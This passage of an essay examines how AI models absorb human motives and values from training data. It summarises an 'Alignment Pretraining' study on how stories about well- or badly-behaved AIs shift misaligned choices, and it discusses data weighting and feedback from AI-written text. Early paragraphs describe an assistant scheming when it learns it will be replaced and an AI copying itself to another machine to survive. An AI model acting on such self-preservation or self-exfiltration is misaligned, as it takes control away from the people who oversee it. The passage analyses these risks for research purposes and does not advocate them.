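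Dearnaley is more worried about what else models learn from human data. He describes a base model as a simulator of the people who wrote its training text. When it produces a human character, that character will usually want to survive and look after its own interests, because most humans do. Each character has its own separate wish to survive, which the base model itself lacks. Dearnaley presumes that when an assistant schemes after learning that a newer model will replace it, some of this imitated behaviour has survived its later training.

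Neither view attributes an evolved drive to the model itself, but they differ over how much this matters. Heylighen is probably right that a model doesn't fear death as an animal does. But the lack of a biological drive isn't enough to make the model safe, because if it controls a company's computers while playing a character who fears death, it might still copy itself to another machine.

Much of the disagreement disappears if we separate knowing human values, serving them and having human motives. A fraudster who befriends lonely widows knows how much they value company, but he doesn't serve their values. A novelist can write a convincing murderer without wanting to kill anyone. Premise 6 requires only that an AI be able to know human values, and a model's ability to imitate selfish people is some evidence that it knows them.

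Having human motives could make an AI worse at serving people, because many evolved desires concern whoever has them. An AI that copied the human desire to survive, for example, would want its own survival rather than a human's. Dearnaley thinks an aligned AI would endorse every human's right not to be killed without claiming that right for itself.

### Training on stories about AI

Training text also contains a lot about how AIs behave, much of it from science fiction and research on what could go wrong. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested in *Alignment Pretraining* whether this affects how a model behaves when it plays an AI assistant. They trained four versions of a fairly small model on different text. The model had 6.9 billion parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts. For two versions, they added AI-written documents, including fake news articles and plot summaries,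 in which AIs behaved badly or well. These documents made up about 1% of the training text.

Tice and colleagues then gave the models 4,174 scenarios, each with a good option and a bad one. In one, an AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to its developers' goals or to the AI's own. The added documents covered scenarios like those in the questions based on articles, but they wrote no documents for the questions based on textbooks. The table gives the percentage of bad choices before any further training.

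| Training text | Questions from articles | Questions from textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus stories of badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus stories of well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

The good stories had a large effect, including in scenarios that the documents hadn't covered. With only two options, random guessing would produce the bad choice half the time. So the 45% rate for ordinary text is weak evidence of a tendency to misbehave, while the 9% rate is strong evidence that the model had learned to pick the good option.

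Tice and colleagues then gave all four versions the same further training as assistants. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the version whose training included the good stories still chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the version trained on ordinary text. Adding the stories only in the last tenth of the base model's training produced most of the benefit. Average scores on tests of general ability fell by at most four percentage points.

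Unexpectedly, after the further training, the version trained on bad stories behaved better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train out of a model that has been exposed to more of it.

These results support Dearnaley's picture of a model that plays characters, and they suggest that developers can change the character with little effort. Both models were trained on the same amount of ordinary human writing, with all its selfishness, but only one was also trained on the good stories. But picking an option in a quiz is much easier than behaving well over weeks of work with real tools, and larger models may respond differently.

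The method teaches a model to behave as its developers think an AI should, so it is more relevant to serving human values than to discovering them. Someone had to decide which choices in the stories were good. If developers wanted the stories to reflect evolved values, they would first have to find out what those values were.

### Choosing the data

A developer who takes the evolutionary view needs to compare unrelated societies, so she should weight her data by society rather than by document. A billion more words from Americans would still describe one society. She should also record speech from people who seldom write, because much of the existing text about foragers comes from visiting anthropologists. Information about the speakers' lives would help too. If childhood scarcity makes people want to keep plenty of food at home, for example, an AI can't learn that rule from anonymous text.

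On the evolutionary view, old text is as valuable as new text, because human genes have changed little in the four thousand years since Babylonian merchants wrote letters. A preference found in both those letters and modern messages is more likely to have evolved than one found only in modern messages. However, ancient writers were a small and privileged group, so their letters are poor evidence of what most people wanted.

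The blank-slate view recommends studying the community that the AI will serve, including members who reject its customs. Atari and colleagues' call for more diverse training data and more diverse annotators, the people who label text or rate answers, suits this view well. But if the developer simply mixes all the text together, she will get an average that may fit no community, so she should also keep track of where each text comes from. Recent text should count for more, because culture changes quickly. She might give a text that is $t$ years old a weight of

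$$2^{-t/H}$$

where $H$ is the time it takes for a text to lose half its weight. If $H$ is ten years, a text from forty years ago counts one-sixteenth as much as a new one.

An existentialist would want data about the particular person's commitments. Other people's writing can show Nadia choices she hadn't thought of, but only she can commit to one. Even her old diaries show only what she used to choose, and she may have changed her mind since.

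Text written by AI complicates all of this, because later models may learn from it. Suppose that a share $h$ of people hold some view, and that it appears in a share $m$ of the relevant text by the current AI. AI-written text makes up a share $a$ of the next model's training data, and each round of training shifts the result by a further amount $b$. The next model's share is then

$$m' = (1-a)\,h + a\,m + b$$

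If this process repeats, the share settles at

$$m^* = h + \frac{b}{1-a}$$

With a shift of 3 percentage points per round, the final error is 3 points if none of the text comes from AIs, 6 points if half does and 30 points if nine-tenths does. The formula holds only if people's own views stay the same, and those views may change if people read what the AI writes.

Someone who wants to recover evolved values can avoid this fairly simply by relying on text from before ChatGPT's public release in 2022, because evolved preferences will hardly have changed since then. The archive would not cover newer inventions, but it would stay useful for a long time.

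A developer who takes the blank-slate view can't rely on a fixed archive of human data, because it would soon be out of date. She needs a steady supply of new material that she knows came from people, such as recorded interviews. She also has to decide how to treat values that people have picked up from AI. On a strict version of her view, these are as genuine as values picked up from parents or newspapers, so the AI's errors would become part of its target once enough people had adopted them.

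An existentialist cares less about who wrote the words than about whether anyone stands by them. If Nadia asks an AI to draft a speech for her sister's wedding, reads it, changes two lines and delivers it because she means it, the speech is evidence of what she values. A thousand restaurant reviews that an AI posted without anyone reading them first are not evidence of anyone's values.
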